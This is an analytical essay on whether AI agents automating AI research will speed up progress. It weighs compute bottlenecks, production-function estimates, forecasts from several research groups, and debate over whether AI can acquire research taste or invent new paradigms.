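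Claude does especially well when someone else sets the goal. In one regular test, it rewrites the code that trains a small model so that the code runs faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic also tested research judgement. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the person's or the model's idea was better. It preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the person's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other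 cases where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

None of these figures measures breakthroughs. OpenAI's count of experiments would be the same whether or not any of them led to a new way of building models. Anthropic's test of judgement comes closer, but it covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already begun.

### How compute limits the gain from extra labour

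Agents supply labour, but their experiments still need processors. Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let *K* be the compute available for experiments, *L* the research labour of people and agents, and *R* the research output, with all three equal to 1 at the start. If compute and labour have equal weight,

*R* = (½*K*<sup>*m*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*m*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>, where *m* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

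The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Researchers can partly replace compute with labour by designing better experiments or by catching a bug before a run starts.

Suppose agents raise labour tenfold while compute stays fixed. At *σ* = 0.5, *m* is −1, so output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Even unlimited labour would only double output, because the compute term, 0.5, remains. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes √(*KL*), and output rises to √10, or about 3.2.

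| Elasticity (*σ*) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate was 2.58.

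Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Those models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible under the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless compute also grows.

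Neither estimate is reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they priced compute differently, which is low enough to imply a ceiling on output, but with equal weights that ceiling would be more than 300 times the original output.

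The choice between the two versions depends partly on how well small proxy experiments predict results at frontier scale. If runs with a thousandth of the frontier's compute are reliable proxies, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one frontier run. But small runs can fail to reveal a design's advantage if it appears only in large models, so a shortage of compute probably holds back new network designs more than it holds back incremental results.

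Compute appears to be scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI reports that over the following week, Astra-class models' share of the processors used for reinforcement learning fell sharply, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Its researchers evidently already had other uses for that capacity.

Agents also need processors to run, and a processor running an agent can't train a model at the same time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could find out how much compute matters by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,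 or both.

### From coding speed to faster progress

Clark reproduces a joint statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories say that the companies may be close to automating AI research, but that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed attempt to predict it, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The calculation has three steps:

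1. Add up the coding labour of people and agents.
2. Combine that labour with compute to get experimental throughput.
3. Multiply throughput by research taste, which stands for how much a company gains from each experiment.

Under the default settings, labour and compute are slight complements, and extra labour brings diminishing returns because the work is done in parallel. If labour and compute have equal weight, increasing coding labour tenfold without adding compute produces only about 1.7 times as many experiments.

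The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A later update by the AI Futures Project gives a simple way to check such dates. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

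Once AI has automated coding, faster coding adds little because compute limits the number of experiments. The fastest scenarios in the model, one of the best-known forecasts of very fast progress, therefore depend mainly on better research taste rather than more experiments. As AI systems get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, research speeds up, which improves their taste further. The group calls the extreme case a "taste-only singularity", which happens only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

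The later update also made the fastest scenarios less likely. A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most improvements to training, and the earlier version ignored this delay.

Other models predict high levels of automation with fewer assumptions. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses eight parameters in place of the AI Futures Model's 33. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. Its author thinks existing trends could produce extremely powerful AI even without full automation of coding or superhuman taste.

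Forethought's analysis of a software intelligence explosion begins at a later point, when AI has taken over all of AI research. It depends on a single number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates even with fixed compute. Assuming researchers working in parallel don't duplicate one another's work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, and about 19% more if *r* is 0.8.

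*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the published estimates of *r*. One Forethought report gave a range of 1 to 4. Another gave a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in computer vision. Other central estimates run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. Most ranges include 1, so these data can't show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

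Cunningham and colleagues put a similar condition in terms a company could measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. By their estimate, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. This is below the threshold, and the true gain was probably smaller because the staff probably overestimated it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

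### Where a new paradigm fits

Most of these models don't represent new paradigms separately. In the AI Futures Model, a new paradigm would appear as a large gain in effective compute, meaning the compute that older methods would need for the same result. Taste is also a simple multiplier. One of the group's forecasters estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. A median researcher who could run four times as many experiments would then make as much progress as the top researcher, including progress towards a new paradigm.

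Tadepalli objects to treating research as a single quantity, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Forethought's *r* has the same problem, because it is calculated by counting every discovery as part of a doubling of efficiency. The analysis also starts with AI that can do all of AI research. It therefore assumes that such systems can invent a paradigm, and a high *r* is not evidence that they can.

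Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If capability lags, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, and if efficiency lags, the same processors have to cover more and more tasks. Either one improves fast enough if its returns exceed 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

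The capability figure comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by the time they take a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. Each doubling of that length then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On this assumption, inventing a paradigm is just a very long task, which AI will be able to do if the trend continues. But the agents that worked for days on unpublished research questions failed because they settled on weak ideas early, with money left to spend, so the difficulty of such work may not come from its length.

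Cunningham and colleagues come closer to separating incremental results from breakthroughs. In one version of their model, AI can improve only some of the algorithms involved in training. As in Amdahl's law, the other algorithms limit the total gain, so progress speeds up only for a time, which they call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with network design.

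They also consider it plausible that agents will keep improving algorithms on benchmarks but remain less effective at making major breakthroughs, such as finding a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. An agent trying to improve a benchmark score might still come across such a method by accident.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* illustrates the division with an imaginary company where 800 of the 1,000 research staff look for gains within the current paradigm and 200 investigate new ones. Automation gives the 800 far more capacity, but they may already have been finding most of the useful gains. The yearly improvement in efficiency might then rise only from 400% to 480%, though it could also double or grow tenfold.

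For the other 200, the benefit depends on how good their ideas are and whether software alone can test them. A robot that can do any physical job, for example, might need data about human perception that no coding agent can collect. The essay also points out that people within a company compete for compute, and faster coding does little to help them persuade managers to use it on an unproven idea.

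Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation might proceed. In the "explosion" version, AI takes over more and more of the work and soon overcomes each bottleneck. In the "fizzle" version, automation also spreads, but research yields too little in return, and capabilities level off. In the Amdahl's law version, new research programmes still depend on people, who continue to set the pace. In the "expanding pie" version, progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. The last two versions allow for a clear difference between running experiments and deciding what the field should do next.

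Each camp at the workshop could explain away unfavourable evidence. If a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress may see limited intelligence, while those who expect fast progress may see a software problem that engineers will soon fix. A rise in the share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous, because agents may be working through the easy tasks first. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work, which would support the expanding-pie version.

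### More output without more progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped test agents on unpublished research questions, distinguish producing research from making progress. Scientists publish many times more papers than they did a century ago, but by most measures science isn't advancing many times faster. From this they argue that production was not the main bottleneck, and that speeding it up may not help. AI could even slow progress if it makes a flawed framework so easy to extend that researchers put off replacing it. The record of drug screening fits this view. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie from a 2025 post by Kapoor.

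Anthropic answers a similar objection by arguing that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas on the scale of the transformer "arrive years apart", and most progress in between comes from enlarging and fixing existing systems, which agents already do well. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each person can direct much more of this work than before.

This is a good answer for forecasting how capable AI systems will be in two years, but it gives little support to the claim about breakthroughs, because on this view they are rare and there is no reason to expect them more often. It may also understate how much breakthroughs contribute, since two ideas seem to account for most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that didn't come from better data.

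Anthropic's experience also gives the sceptics some support. After agents began writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Anthropic thinks organisations may get better at spotting and removing such bottlenecks. If its staff must choose among many more projects, the quality of their choices matters more.

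### Whether scale can supply the next paradigm

Some researchers think current methods lack something that larger models won't provide. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has long argued that language models lack an adequate understanding of the physical world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, and that models generalise much worse than people. Toner and colleagues also note that current systems don't build up skills over time as people do.

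Kokotajlo finds most arguments of this kind unconvincing, because deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. But in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, he called limits on continual learning (learning while in use) and data efficiency (learning from few examples) especially plausible. The group's model doesn't represent either as a barrier that requires a new idea. The forecasters instead adjust its results by hand. In that forecast, one of them moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

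Anthropic also considers a future in which progress stalls. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress might require replacing the transformer. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. But those measurements would not reveal a missing ability that has no good test. Toner and colleagues, for instance, found few ways to measure continual learning at the time.

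Even if the next paradigm requires a new idea, agents could help it arrive sooner. In his essay on when paradigms will arrive, Alexander expects companies to have alternative proposals ready in case scaling fails. Agents could quickly turn many of these into working code, so the wait for the new paradigm would depend on how many full-scale tests a company could afford. Agents would help much less if nobody has had the right idea yet, or if testing it requires years of new data.

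### Automating research taste

The most optimistic forecasters expect AI to learn to supply the ideas as well. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't regard "getting there" as the core challenge and is more concerned, Kahn reports, with keeping people involved in the process of improvement.

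Better research taste would be valuable even if it never led to a new paradigm. Going from median to top human taste would speed up research about fourfold, by the AI Futures Project's figures, whereas ten times the coding labour yielded only 1.7 times the experiments in the earlier calculation. Similarly, in drug discovery, a better test can be worth more than many extra tests.

Taste, however, is hard to teach a model. A computer can check a program in seconds, so developers can train a model on millions of such checks, but a major research decision may take years to prove right or wrong, and nobody can rerun a field's history to see where another choice would have led. Iyer makes this point in *Does AI speed up research?* and concludes that taste remains the main bottleneck.

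Iyer also describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that compares research to picking apples. An agent picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, but can't reach the higher ones. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work. Running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth, because the second run largely repeated the first. If the model is right, more agents of the same ability soon run out of things to find, and a more capable agent is worth more than many extra copies.

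The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update mentions preliminary findings from P-Zero Research that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable outcomes. Partly because of this work, one forecaster raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste will improve. The evidence is weaker for tasks with no score to learn from. On the safety proposals in TASTE, models agreed with experts much less often than experts agreed with each other. AI may therefore become very good at choosing among incremental experiments well before it can recognise a promising new framework.

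Even ideas from a system with excellent taste would need testing. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expects companies with abundant AI labour to turn to research that needs less compute. Theory, faster code and some work on training data would be natural choices. But if the next paradigm's advantage appears only in large models, a company that favours low-compute research will be slower to find it.
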